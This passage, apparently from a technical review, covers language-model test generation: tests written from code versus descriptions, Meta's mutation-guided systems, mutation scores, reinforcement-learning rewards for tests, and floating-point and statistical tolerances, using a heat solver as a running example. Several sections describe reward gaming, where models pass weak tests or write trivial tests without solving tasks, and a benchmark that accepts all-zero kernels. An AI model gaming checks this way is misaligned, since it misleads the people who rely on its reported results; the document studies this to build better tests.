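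| What the prompt contains | Fault-revealing tests | Misguided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| Faulty code and a description | 3.17% | 3.80% |
| Neither code nor description | 2.52% | 1.62% |
| Description only | 4.50% | 2.69% |
| Description only, after a search for mistakes | 4.98% | 1.91% |

Giving the model a description as well as the code helped very little, so the benefit came from replacing the code with the description. Removing the code without describing the method did not help either, because the model then had to guess its behaviour. Only 57 per cent of the resulting tests passed on at least one version of the program, compared with 81 per cent of tests written from a description.

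The improvement is larger when counted by method. On average, models found the fault in 45 of the 318 methods when they worked from the code, 73 when they worked from the simple description, and 87 when they had searched for mistakes first. Searching for mistakes also led some models to invent requirements, which raised the share of tests that failed on both versions from 16 to 18 per cent.

Tests generated from a description of faulty code can expose the fault because the model infers what the method should do from its name, its context and patterns learned from similar programs. One faulty method inserted text into a web page without converting special characters. The simple description left out the conversion, and no test found the fault. The model that had searched for mistakes included the conversion in its description, and five of the resulting tests found the fault.

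Two people also read all 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with the stronger prompt. They judged that 62 per cent described the correct behaviour and 15 per cent repeated the fault. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 47 and 21 per cent. The remaining descriptions neither repeated the fault nor stated what would correct it.

For the heat solver, the outcome would depend on how the description presents r. If it defines r as D dt / dx, the tests will contain the same fault as the code. If it states only that the function advances the heat equation, a model has to supply the square of dx itself, and may well do so. A model is less likely to guess the intention behind an unusual scientific method, so a description by the scientist who derived the equations is probably much more useful there than one by a model that has read only the code.

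Even an independent description does not ensure correct expected results. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faults in Python programs written by five language models, again leaving out the easy ones. The models then wrote tests for the faulty programs, and the researchers selected from these tests until the selection matched the coverage or mutation score of the full collection. The inputs in the selected tests triggered about a third of the faults, but the assertions detected only 1 to 2 per cent.

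Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that had triggered a fault, hid the code, and asked the models to write new assertions from the task description. In suites chosen by mutation score, fault detection rose by 6.6 percentage points on average. The best result was a rise from 1 to 28.6 per cent, for GPT-5-mini on one benchmark.

Detection did not change in suites chosen by line or branch coverage. The paper explains that only the assertions differed, which is puzzling because assertions determine whether a test detects a fault that its input has triggered. The figures therefore call for some caution, but even in the best case, models given both a fault-revealing input and a description of the task missed about 70 per cent of the faults.

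### Tests that are meant to fail

Meta has tried to avoid the Regression Only Trap by generating tests that should fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines changes to the company's code before they take effect. It looks for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. The old version thus supplies the expected result, but a failure proves only that the behaviour has changed, and programmers usually change code to make it behave differently.

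To save resources, the system concentrates on changes that another program has rated as risky. For each change, a language model reads the code, title and summary and infers what the programmer wanted to achieve. It then lists mistakes that somebody could make in doing so, and creates a mutant of the old version for each one. Next, it writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on a mutant. The system then runs these tests on the programmer's new version, where any failure may indicate a real fault.

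The researchers compared this method with others and generated 22,126 tests in all, of which 231 became candidates. With the method based on the programmer's purpose, 6.4 per cent of tests became candidates, compared with 2.5 per cent for a simpler method that treats the whole change as if it were a fault. For ordinary hardening tests, written without knowledge of the change, the rate was between 0.8 and 2 per cent.

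Most candidates are false alarms, so the system sorts them in two ways. First, it applies fixed rules based on familiar patterns. Under these rules, a test is probably wrong if the testing software broke down, or if the test requires one function to call another an exact number of times. A candidate is more promising if a value switches from true to false although nobody edited the line that defines it, or if the programmer meant only to reorganise the code and its behaviour changed anyway. Second, several language models estimate how likely it is that the programmer did not expect the new behaviour.

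Becker and colleagues report that discarding the candidates that the language models scored lowest reduced human review by about 70 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the rejected candidates were false alarms, but the researchers acknowledge that this figure means little, because nearly all candidates are false alarms and a program that rejected every one would also score well.

It is harder to tell how well the scores identify real faults. The rules and the language models agreed little more than chance would predict, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign that they detect different things. They also compared the scores for changes that human reviewers had accepted with the scores for changes that had been abandoned or sent back. The difference was significant and in the expected direction in five of six comparisons for the simpler method, but in only one of six for the method based on the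 programmer's purpose.

People made the final selection. Over about six weeks in 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious changes. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. The other 33 engineers spent at most a few minutes answering, because the team described the change in behaviour and asked whether they had intended it, without asking them to read a test.

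This works best when the question is simple. Becker and colleagues note that an engineer can quickly judge a value that has switched from true to false, but may take far longer to judge a reordered part of a large data structure. Many changes in scientific output are also hard to judge. A climate scientist may not know whether a slightly different temperature field is an improvement, a fault or a harmless effect of rounding.

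If the heat solver's `run` is correct today and a programmer deletes the exponent while tidying the code, a test with dx = 0.5 will pass on the old version and fail on the new one. The system can then ask the programmer whether the middle cell should be 0.75 after one step instead of 0.5. But if the exponent was missing from the start, both versions give 0.75 and the system finds no difference to report.

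## Measuring whether tests find faults, and training models on that measure

The heat solver's two generated tests, both with dx = 1, have full coverage but cannot detect the missing exponent. To learn whether tests would find a mistake, researchers plant faults in a program and count how many the tests detect. This count can also serve as a reward for training language models to write better tests.

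### The mutation score

A mutation testing tool makes many mutants of a program and runs the tests on each. A test detects a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can detect them. The score leaves out these equivalent mutants:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

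Here are ten mutants of the correct `heat.py`, with the result of running the two tests on each:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| In `step`, subtract the bracket instead of adding it | Detected |
| In `step`, change `2*u[i]` to `3*u[i]` | Detected |
| In `step`, subtract `u[i-1]` instead of adding it | Detected |
| In `run`, divide D by dt instead of multiplying | Detected |
| In `run`, change `r > 0.5` to `r < 0.5` | Detected |
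| In `run`, replace the line that raises the error with `pass` | Detected |
| In `run`, change the exponent of dx from 2 to 1 | Not detected |
| In `run`, change `r > 0.5` to `r >= 0.5` | Not detected |
| In `step`, change `(i+1) % n` to `(i+1) - n` | Equivalent |
| In `run`, change `dx**2` to `(-dx)**2` | Equivalent |

The ninth mutant is equivalent because Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so `(i+1) - n` always refers to the same cell as `(i+1) % n`. The tests detect six of the eight remaining mutants, which gives a score of 6 / (10 − 2) = 75 per cent. A developer can use the two missed mutants to decide which tests to add. A test with dx = 0.5 detects the changed exponent and raises the score to 87.5 per cent. A test with r exactly 0.5 detects the other mutant, and coverage stays at 100 per cent throughout.

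No program can identify every equivalent mutant, and misclassifying mutants distorts the score. If the two undetected mutants were mistaken for equivalent ones, the score would be 6 / 6, or 100 per cent. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, asked the small model GPT-4o mini to write a test for each of several thousand mutants, and let it declare a mutant equivalent. Most of the mutants it declared equivalent were not. Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving equivalent mutants in the denominator, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

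### Whether the scores track real faults

Planted faults stand in for the real mistakes programmers make. Two earlier studies, mostly of tests written by people, had cast doubt on coverage and mutation score as predictors of how well a test suite finds faults. Suites with higher scores did find more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis for tests written by language models. They had 11 models write 101,123 tests from the faulty and corrected versions of the same 318 Java methods used in their work on misleading code.

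When the models worked from corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also found more of the real faults. The correlation across models was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and it was the same for mutation score, the share of all mutants detected. Differences in the number of tests explained little of this, since cutting every suite to ten tests still gave correlations of 0.86 for branch coverage and 0.83 for mutation score. With only three tests per suite, both fell to about 0.7.

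Among suites from a single model, however, the correlations were weak. A developer can therefore use these scores to choose between models, but they are little help in choosing between two suites from the same model. The correlations may be weak partly because the researchers averaged over samples of 100 methods, and such averages differ little when one model wrote all the tests. The comparison across models is also weak because it rests on 13 data points. Nine models contributed one point each, and two contributed two each because the researchers ran them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

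When the models worked from faulty code, coverage barely predicted whether the tests would reveal the fault, even across models. Mutation score does not apply here, because a mutation tool needs tests that pass on the existing code. Somebody must first remove the failing tests, including any that reveal the fault. A high mutation score is therefore evidence that the tests will detect later changes, provided the code was correct when the model generated the tests.

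Coverage has also become less useful for comparing models, because most now reach nearly all of the code in small programs. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 classes. Coverage was close to its maximum for all of them. Mutation scores ranged from 90.2 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 88.3 per cent for tests written by people. This does not show that the models did better, because each score includes only the classes on which that set of tests ran to completion, and the human tests ran on more classes. The choice of model explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in mutation score, and the choice among four prompts about half a per cent, so a more elaborate prompt is unlikely to make much difference.

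Testing on real faults avoids the need for a stand-in measure, though it can be hard to do fairly. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a test for each of 29 faults from the history of open-source Python projects. The model's tests revealed 20 of the faults (69.0 per cent), while the projects' own tests revealed five (17.2 per cent). Average line coverage was nearly the same, at 88.5 per cent for the model's tests and 84.8 per cent for those written by people, although these averages also include 23 other tasks.

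The paper acknowledges that the model had a large advantage. The prompt could include a description of the fault and the developers' patch for it, whereas the developers had written their tests before the fault was discovered, or for other purposes. The patch shows which line was wrong and what the code should do instead, so a developer with the same information might have done as well as the model. The result supports using a model to write a regression test just after somebody fixes a fault. It is not evidence that models find unknown faults four times as often as people do, and Vathana and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear without the description and patch.

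### Generating tests from mutants at Meta

Mutants can also tell a model what to test. Meta built a system called ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) to protect its products against particular kinds of fault, beginning with breaches of privacy. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it works:

1. A language model receives a class, its existing tests and an example of an earlier privacy fault. It writes a version of the class that contains a similar fault.
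2. The system builds this mutant and runs the existing tests on it. It keeps the mutant only if they all pass, because a failure would mean that the project can already detect the fault.
3. The system discards mutants identical to the original. It asks the model whether each remaining mutant really behaves differently.
4. The model receives the original and the mutant, and writes tests that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
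5. The system runs these tests on both versions. Those that build, pass reliably on the original and fail on the mutant go to an engineer for review.

The system sent all its prompts to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that is now old. In November and December 2024, Meta applied the system to 10,795 classes from products such as WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The model generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 built and passed the existing tests. The system classified 4,660 of these as different from the original, and produced 571 tests that detected a mutant no earlier test had caught.

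Almost half of these tests, 277, executed no line that the existing tests had missed. A generator that selects tests by coverage, as Meta's earlier tool TestGen-LLM does, would have discarded them. TestGen-LLM produced tests for six times as many classes as ACH, but its tests detected 2.4 per cent of the mutants, compared with 15 per cent for ACH's.

Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73 per cent. They considered only 36 per cent to be possibly or definitely relevant to privacy, but often accepted the others because those tests covered new code or an awkward special case. The WhatsApp team accepted 56 per cent and the Messenger team 90 per cent. Foster and colleagues suspect this difference reflects the teams' habits more than the quality of the tests. Nobody measured how many real privacy faults the tests later prevented.

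At first, the model identified only 47 per cent of the equivalent mutants in a hand-checked sample. Many of these mutants contained no change except a new comment announcing a fault, such as a note that the code now skipped a check, and the comment often led the model to judge them not equivalent. When the system removed added comments and discarded identical copies before asking the model, the share it identified rose to 96 per cent. An equivalent mutant that the model misses wastes computing time but never reaches an engineer, because no test can pass on the original and fail on an exact equivalent.

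ACH assumes that the original class is correct, so its tests are hardening tests. If the class already leaks private data, the tests may well record the leak as correct behaviour.

### Mutants for scientific programs

An ordinary mutation tool swaps a plus for a minus, reverses a comparison or changes a number by one. Making these changes requires knowledge of the programming language's grammar but not of the program's subject. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* that such changes miss many of the mistakes that matter in science, such as a wrong unit conversion, an unsuitable boundary condition or a less accurate numerical method. These mistakes often involve several parts of the code, and creating realistic ones requires some knowledge of the mathematics.

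The earlier fault at the join of the ring, a wrong boundary condition, shows the difference. A tool that deletes `% n` from `step` changes the same part of the code, but the program then crashes at the last cell, so any test of `step` detects the mutant. To reproduce the original fault, which doesn't crash the program, the tool would have to add a rule for the end cells, which it can't do by changing a single symbol. A suite could therefore score well on ordinary mutants without using a starting row that reveals the original fault.

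Li and colleagues propose a "semantic mutation score", which has the same formula as the ordinary one but uses mutants that break a scientific or mathematical property. They define five kinds:

| What the mutant breaks | Example |
|---|---|
| Conservation: a total that should stay fixed | A statistics program no longer makes its probabilities add up to 1 |
| Monotonicity: a quantity that should move in one direction | A heat solver occasionally takes a negative time step |
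| Convergence: the error should shrink at a known rate | A heat solver uses a first-order formula where it should use a second-order one |
| Trajectory: the path of a system over time | A simulation of a chaotic system swaps two of its variables |
| Order of accuracy: a better method should give a better answer | A solver for linear equations stops reordering rows to limit rounding error |

Three language models wrote 292 of these mutants for 12 small programs, including a one-dimensional heat solver. The researchers compared them with 1,250 mutants that Cosmic Ray, an ordinary mutation tool, made from the same programs. Only 15 of the 292 (5.14 per cent) had the same code as a Cosmic Ray mutant, and none of those 15 targeted convergence, trajectory or order of accuracy.

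The small overlap confirms that the new mutants are different programs. It doesn't show whether different tests are needed to detect them, because a test that detects simple faults may also detect complicated ones. Mutation testing has long relied on that assumption. Li and colleagues doubt that it extends to scientific faults, but comparing the mutants' code cannot show whether they are right.

They used the score to assess metamorphic relations, which are rules that link the outputs of related runs. A set of relations detects a mutant if at least one of them holds for the original program and fails for the mutant. The mean score was 0.275 when the relations and the planted fault concerned the same property, and 0.061 when they concerned different properties. The heat solver shows a similar pattern if the only check is that the total heat stays the same. The fault at the join reduces the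 total from 1 to 0.75 in one step from [1, 0, 0, 0, 0], so the check fails. The missing exponent makes heat spread at the wrong speed but does not change the total, so the check passes.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks from the two means. Before the experiment, the researchers registered a target of 0.474 for the difference, measured by Cliff's delta. This measure is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 if every matched score exceeds every unmatched one. The result was 0.323 with mutants from one model and 0.314 with mutants from three. The study was small, and the researchers calculated that it would miss the target about half the time even if the true difference were exactly 0.474. It also missed its three other registered targets.

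The absolute scores are also low. Relations aimed at the right property still missed nearly three-quarters of the mutants on average, and the relations detected none in 45 of the 60 combinations of program and property. For now, the score is more useful for showing which kinds of mistake a set of checks misses than for certifying that the checks are good enough.

### Rewarding a model for tests that discriminate

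A useful test accepts correct code and rejects faulty code, and a computer can check both by running the test. Test writing therefore suits reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need good tests to imitate, but someone has to supply the programs to run its tests on.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, use perhaps the simplest version. Each test consists of an input and an expected output, and its reward is:

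```
reward = 1  if correct_program(input) == expected
            and faulty_program(input) != expected
reward = 0  otherwise
```

Tests copied from the examples in the task also earn no reward. Suppose the correct program is the heat solver and the faulty one lacks the exponent. The generator's original test, with dx = 1, earns 0 because both programs pass it. `test_copied_from_output` earns 0 because the correct program fails it, and `test_from_formula` earns 1.

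The reward must require both that correct code passes the tests and that faulty code fails them. A model rewarded whenever correct code passes can succeed by writing trivial tests, a failure that *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls "permissiveness collapse". If the reward depended only on rejecting faulty code, the model could write absurd expected results that every program fails.

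The full reward is hard to learn from at the start, because a weak model almost never meets both conditions. Xu and colleagues therefore first reward tests that the correct program passes. They switch to the full reward once about three-quarters of the tests meet this condition, and then choose faulty programs from the model's recent failures. The same model learns to write both programs and tests, so its tests have to catch the mistakes it currently makes.

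They tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On TACO, a collection of programming competition tasks, the model solved 14.4 per cent of problems at the first attempt before training and 24.1 per cent after. When it wrote 16 solutions to each problem and used its own tests to choose one, it solved 18.7 per cent before training and 35.4 per cent after. Choosing this way helped much more after training, which suggests that the tests had improved along with the programs.

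Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier trained two separate models against each other in a method called UTRL. One writes programs, and the other writes a group of tests for each task. The method first sets aside any test that a known correct program fails. The test writer's main reward is the share of the other model's programs that fail at least one remaining test. For example, if three of five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. A second reward, for the share of valid tests, includes a penalty for very small groups, because a single trivial test would otherwise earn the full reward.

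The coding model is rewarded for passing the valid tests. As it improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler, and the tester has to find more unusual inputs to expose them. Lee and colleagues then used the tests to choose the best of several programs. Tests from Qwen3-4B after training improved the chosen programs 3.1 times as much as its tests from before training. The coding model did about as well as one trained on the trusted tests that came with the tasks.

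### What happens when the tests are weak

A coding model can earn a reward for passing a weak test without solving the task. A function that always returns [0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0] would pass the heat solver's first test, and so would the solver without its exponent. If training rewards such programs, the model becomes more likely to write them.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often generated tests accept wrong programs. Its method, CURE, trains one model to write both code and tests. It uses trusted tests, rather than a known correct program, to sort the model's solutions into right and wrong ones. If a generated test accepts every right solution, it gains a point for each wrong solution it rejects. If it rejects any right solution, it loses a point for each wrong solution it accepts.

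Training on 4,500 problems raised the share of generated tests with a correct expected result by an average of 37.8 percentage points across five benchmarks. The share of problems solved rose by 5.3 points at the first attempt, and by 9.0 points when the model used 16 tests to choose among 16 solutions. The gain for tests was much larger, but a test with a correct expected result may still be easy to pass. Even with the full reward, wrong solutions passed a correct test 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.2 per cent under a simpler reward based only on whether right solutions passed.

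Using many tests helps only if they differ. Nunez and Najafirad point out that a model tends to choose typical inputs repeatedly. Ten tests with dx = 1 would be no better than one at finding the missing exponent. Their method removes similar tests and rewards a test according to how much its result reveals about which programs are correct. *Code-A1* (2026) keeps a record of tests that the coding model has failed, so that the model cannot get a high reward by passing new tests while repeating old mistakes. In *ATGen* (2025), a separate model keeps producing programs whose faults are harder to expose.

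Most of this work concerns short competition problems, but *ExecCritic* (2026) applies the criterion to whole software projects. A test gets no reward unless it fails on the faulty version of the project and passes on the corrected one. If it does both, the reward increases with how well the test separates good repair attempts from bad ones.

These methods still need trusted programs or trusted tests. As Liang and colleagues note, UTRL replaces trusted tests with trusted programs, while CURE does the reverse. *ZeroCoder* (2026) tries to do without either by comparing the model's programs and tests only with each other. But its tester is weak at first, and problems that are too easy or too hard provide no useful signal.

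Programming competitions offer thousands of tasks with correct solutions and exact outputs, but a research group with a new simulation may have neither. The group could create faulty programs by planting faults in its solver, but calculating the reward also requires a correct program. If the group mistakenly treated the solver without the exponent as correct and a properly written solver as faulty, `test_copied_from_output` would earn a reward and `test_from_formula` would earn none.

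## Setting tolerances for rounding error, approximation error and random output

The heat solver tests so far compare numbers with `==`, which requires every digit to agree. This works only because values such as 0.25 and 0.5 are exact in binary. With r = 0.45, still below the limit of 0.5, a hand calculation turns [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] into [0, 0.45, 0.1, 0.45, 0]. The correct `step` function returns 0.09999999999999998 in the middle cell, so a test with `==` fails.

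### Why exact equality fails

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The usual format in science, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The 0.9 in the calculation above has no finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest value it can. Most later operations round again. The relative error of one rounding is at most u, the unit roundoff, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision.

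Rounding makes the order of additions matter. *Clone and graft* (2015), on testing scientific applications, gives an example with the numbers 1, −1 and 10⁻²⁰:

```
(1 + (-1)) + 1e-20  =  1e-20
1 + ((-1) + 1e-20)  =  0
```

In the second line, −1 + 10⁻²⁰ needs more digits than the format has, so it rounds to −1. A new compiler, another processor or a higher optimisation level can change the order of operations and make tests fail even though nobody has edited the program. The order can also change between runs on the same machine. *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) mentions specialised AI processors on which partial results from parallel threads arrive in an unpredictable order.

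Two nearly equal results can still differ in the printed files when fewer digits are printed. To five decimal places, 0.123444999 becomes 0.12344 and 0.123445001 becomes 0.12345. *Cholla-MHD* (2024) explains that the developers of Cholla, an astrophysics program, instead count how many steps apart two results are on the list of numbers the computer can represent. By this measure, the solver's 0.09999999999999998 is two steps from 0.1.

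### Rounding, approximation and faults

A numerical result can differ from the expected one because of rounding, because the method only approximates the equation, or because the program contains a fault. A longer run of the heat solver shows how much these three effects can differ in size. The ring has length 1 and 50 cells, D is 1, and dt is 0.0001, so r is 0.25. The starting temperatures follow one cosine wave around the ring, from 1 degree above the average to 1 degree below it. After 500 steps, the exact solution of the heat equation in the warmest cell is 0.138911 degrees above the average.

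| Program | Warmest cell | Distance from exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solver | 0.138731 | 0.00018 |
| Solver that stops one step early | 0.139280 | 0.00037 |
| Solver without the exponent | 0.961339 | 0.82 |

The distance of 0.00018 in the first row is approximation error caused by the cell width and time step. Rounding contributes less than 10⁻¹³ over the whole run. The missing exponent is obvious here, but stopping one step early causes an error only twice as large as the approximation error, and a test with a tolerance of 0.001 would still pass.

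The test becomes much stricter if the expected value comes from the solver's formula instead of the exact solution. Each step multiplies this wave by 1 − 4r sin²(π/50), so the expected value is that factor to the power of 500. The output of a correct program then differs from the expected value only by rounding error. A tolerance of 10⁻¹² leaves ample room for that error and rejects the early stop, which is off by 0.00055. However, this test cannot reveal a mistake in the formula, because the expected value relies on it too.

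The size of a rounding error can be estimated in advance. For a sum of n terms, *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives a worst-case error of about n × u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is the unit roundoff. Positive and negative errors usually cancel in part, so the observed error is closer to √n × u times that sum. For a million terms, these two multipliers are about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹³ in double precision, but 0.06 and 0.00006 in single precision. A scientist can estimate the approximation error by repeating the run with a finer grid and a shorter time step and measuring how much the answer changes, as in a convergence study. Faults have no typical size, so no tolerance can separate them all from harmless differences.

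### Absolute and relative tolerance

The simplest tolerance is absolute, meaning that the test accepts any difference below a fixed number. *Extending DUNE* (2016), which describes additions to a library for solving differential equations, explains why this is not enough. Two numbers that are both much smaller than the tolerance always count as equal, while for very large numbers the gap between neighbouring floating-point values can exceed the tolerance, which makes the test as strict as `==`. A relative tolerance, which is a fraction of the expected value, avoids both problems but allows no difference at all when the expected value is zero. The usual rule therefore adds the two:

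```
accept if |computed - expected| <= atol + rtol * |expected|
```

The absolute part of the tolerance, `atol`, matters most for values near zero, and the relative part, `rtol`, matters most for large values. The `allclose` function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, sets `atol` to 10⁻⁸ and `rtol` to 10⁻⁵ by default.

These defaults are unsafe for small quantities. Suppose a structural program should report that a stiff part moves by 10⁻⁹ metres, but a fault makes it return zero. The test passes because the difference is 10⁻⁹ and the rule allows slightly more than 10⁻⁸. It would also pass if the reported movement were ten times too large or in the wrong direction. Expressing the result in nanometres would expose the fault, because the expected value would then be 1 and the tolerance about 0.00001.

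Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, found the same failure in KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) written by language models. In one task, the kernel must turn 393,216 numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The benchmark's absolute tolerance is 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every official trial. Developers also use pass-or-fail results like these as rewards when they train models to write kernels.

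A tolerance can also be looser than the number written in the test. In pytest, the Python testing library, the function `approx` applies an absolute tolerance of 10⁻¹² even if the programmer specifies only a relative one. The developers of a physics package measured the tolerance that each of their assertions enforced. According to *sft-wick* (2026), this absolute tolerance had weakened 22 assertions in earlier releases, and two could not fail. The developers used other methods to check the behaviour those two were meant to test and found no wrong results.

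### Choosing a tolerance for a particular calculation

A suitable tolerance depends on the typical size of the result, on how strongly the calculation magnifies small errors, and on the error of the method. A rough formula combines them:

```
tolerance = safety factor * (K * sqrt(n) * u * size + method error)
```

Here n is the number of operations in which rounding errors build up, and K is the condition number, the factor by which a calculation can magnify relative errors in its input. Subtracting nearly equal numbers makes K large. For example, the stored value of 1.000001 can be wrong by about 10⁻¹⁶. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.000001 with the same absolute error, which is now one part in 10¹⁰ of the result, so K is about a million. The heat solver does not magnify errors, because with r at most 0.5 each new temperature is a weighted average of old ones. The method error belongs in the formula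 only if the expected value comes from the exact solution or from a different method.

Because K depends on the input, one tolerance may not suit every test. Du and colleagues multiplied the inputs to a sum of 4,096 mixed-sign terms by 300. The terms still largely cancelled, but the rounding errors grew with them, so a correct kernel exceeded the tolerance. They also reconstructed a published recipe for generating extreme inputs, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Shi found that the smallest tolerance that would accept every correct version of one kernel was 0.00625 for ordinary random inputs but 0.125 for inputs with almost no variation.

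Shi's tool, numoracle, therefore calculates a separate tolerance for every number in the output. The tester writes a short reference program that specifies where the kernel rounds and in which format. The tool runs this program in double precision on the kernel's input and tracks how large the rounding errors could become at each step. In the main trials, it raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two types of graphics processor. On one of the processors, it detected 116 of 124 mutants, while four fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the hardware and about rounding errors averaging out, and checking the output typically took about 80 times as long as running the kernel.

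Most research groups will not analyse every operation, but they can test a tolerance by experiment. For *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of 50 physics simulation tasks, researchers first rebuilt each reference program with a compiler setting that changes the rounding of nearly every arithmetic expression. In the 45 tasks that compare outputs directly, the results changed by at most 18 per cent of the tolerance. The researchers then planted 36 plausible faults, such as a missing term or a wrong sign, across nine of the tasks. Every fault caused an error larger than the tolerance. Half of these errors were more than about 1,600 times the tolerance, but the smallest was only 1.07 times the tolerance on one set of inputs.

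That close case was a fluid simulation in which the planted fault made an iterative solver stop too early. The reference solver also stops before reaching the exact answer, and its remaining error used up more than half of the tolerance even for correct programs, while rounding contributed almost nothing. A more accurate reference would leave more room than a looser tolerance would, without making faults harder to detect.

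### Testing random output

Many scientific programs draw random numbers, including some that simulate heat diffusion. Such a program can place 10,000 walkers in the middle cell and let each one move left with probability r, move right with probability r, or stay. With r = 0.25, about half of them should still be in the middle after one step, which matches the 0.5 that the ordinary solver gives. The share will rarely be exactly half, so the test's tolerance must allow for how far the share can stray by chance.

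If a single random value has variance σ², the sum of n independent values has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error of the mean:

```
standard error = sigma / sqrt(n)
```

Each walker counts as 1 if it stays and 0 if it leaves, so σ is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. With 10,000 walkers, the standard error is 0.5/100 = 0.005. For large n, the mean is nearly normally distributed, so it falls more than three standard errors from its expected value only about 0.27 per cent of the time. A test that accepts any share from 0.485 to 0.515 therefore gives a false alarm in about one run in 370.

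False alarms become more likely as a test suite grows. The chance that 100 independent tests of this kind all pass on correct code is 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or about 76 per cent, so at least one fails in about 24 per cent of runs. Keeping the rate for the whole suite at 1 per cent requires a band of about 3.9 standard errors for each test.

A wider band misses more faults. Suppose a mistake changes r from 0.25 to 0.255, so that 49 per cent of the walkers stay in the middle. That share is two standard errors below the correct one, and the original test detects the mistake in only about 16 per cent of runs. With 40,000 walkers, the standard error halves and the detection rate rises to about 84 per cent, while the false alarm rate stays the same. Using more samples is the only way to improve either rate without worsening the other, but it requires more computing time.

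The formula assumes that the samples are independent. In many simulations each state depends on the one before, so a thousand successive values may contain only as much information as fifty independent ones, and the true standard error is larger than σ/√n. The normal distribution may also fit poorly when a test checks a single value or the average of a small sample. *FASER* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) uses inequalities that hold for almost any distribution. Under one of these, Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a value lies three or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 11 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.27 per cent requires a tolerance of about 19 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

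### Fixed seeds and repeated runs

Programmers often avoid the problem by fixing the seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The program then draws the same sequence every time, so the test always gives the same result. This helps in finding the cause of a failure, but the test covers only one of the many sequences the program could draw. If the walkers with the wrong r happen to pass with the chosen seed, the test will miss the error on every run.

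Fixed seeds also make tests fragile. If a programmer reorders two random draws, every later result can change even though the program is still correct. Fixing only one seed may not be enough, since a program can use several random number generators. Dutta and colleagues built FLASH, a tool that runs a test with many seeds and reports which ones make it fail. In 20 machine-learning projects, it found 11 unstable tests that nobody had reported. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed seed for quick daytime checks and new, recorded seeds for longer overnight runs.

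Some teams rerun a failed test and ignore the failure if the second run passes. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but for the fault that changes r to 0.255, it would cut the detection rate from 16 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) likewise warns that reruns can hide real faults. Apart from tests that depend on the order in which they run, the study attributes most flaky (unstable) tests in Python to network access and randomness.

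### How developers choose tolerances

Numerical libraries commonly use an error bound based on theory, according to *Interface for Sparse Linear Algebra Operations* (2024). In GPU and machine-learning libraries, developers more often pick a number by hand and raise it when a test fails. Shi searched the histories of 11 GPU kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. One test in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, set both `atol` and `rtol` to 0.5. It missed a fault that read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted the output, partly because it also checked only a small part of that output.

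*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes setting tolerances from the errors of earlier correct runs. These tolerances were typically about 200 times tighter than the hand-picked ones and raised the number of faulty runs detected from 1,805 to 2,034 out of 2,467, with 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct runs. Shi used a similar method, but it wrongly rejected between 31 and 41 per cent of later correct runs when PyTorch, a machine-learning library, supplied the expected values. The inputs may explain the difference, since a tolerance learned from one kind of input can be too strict for another.

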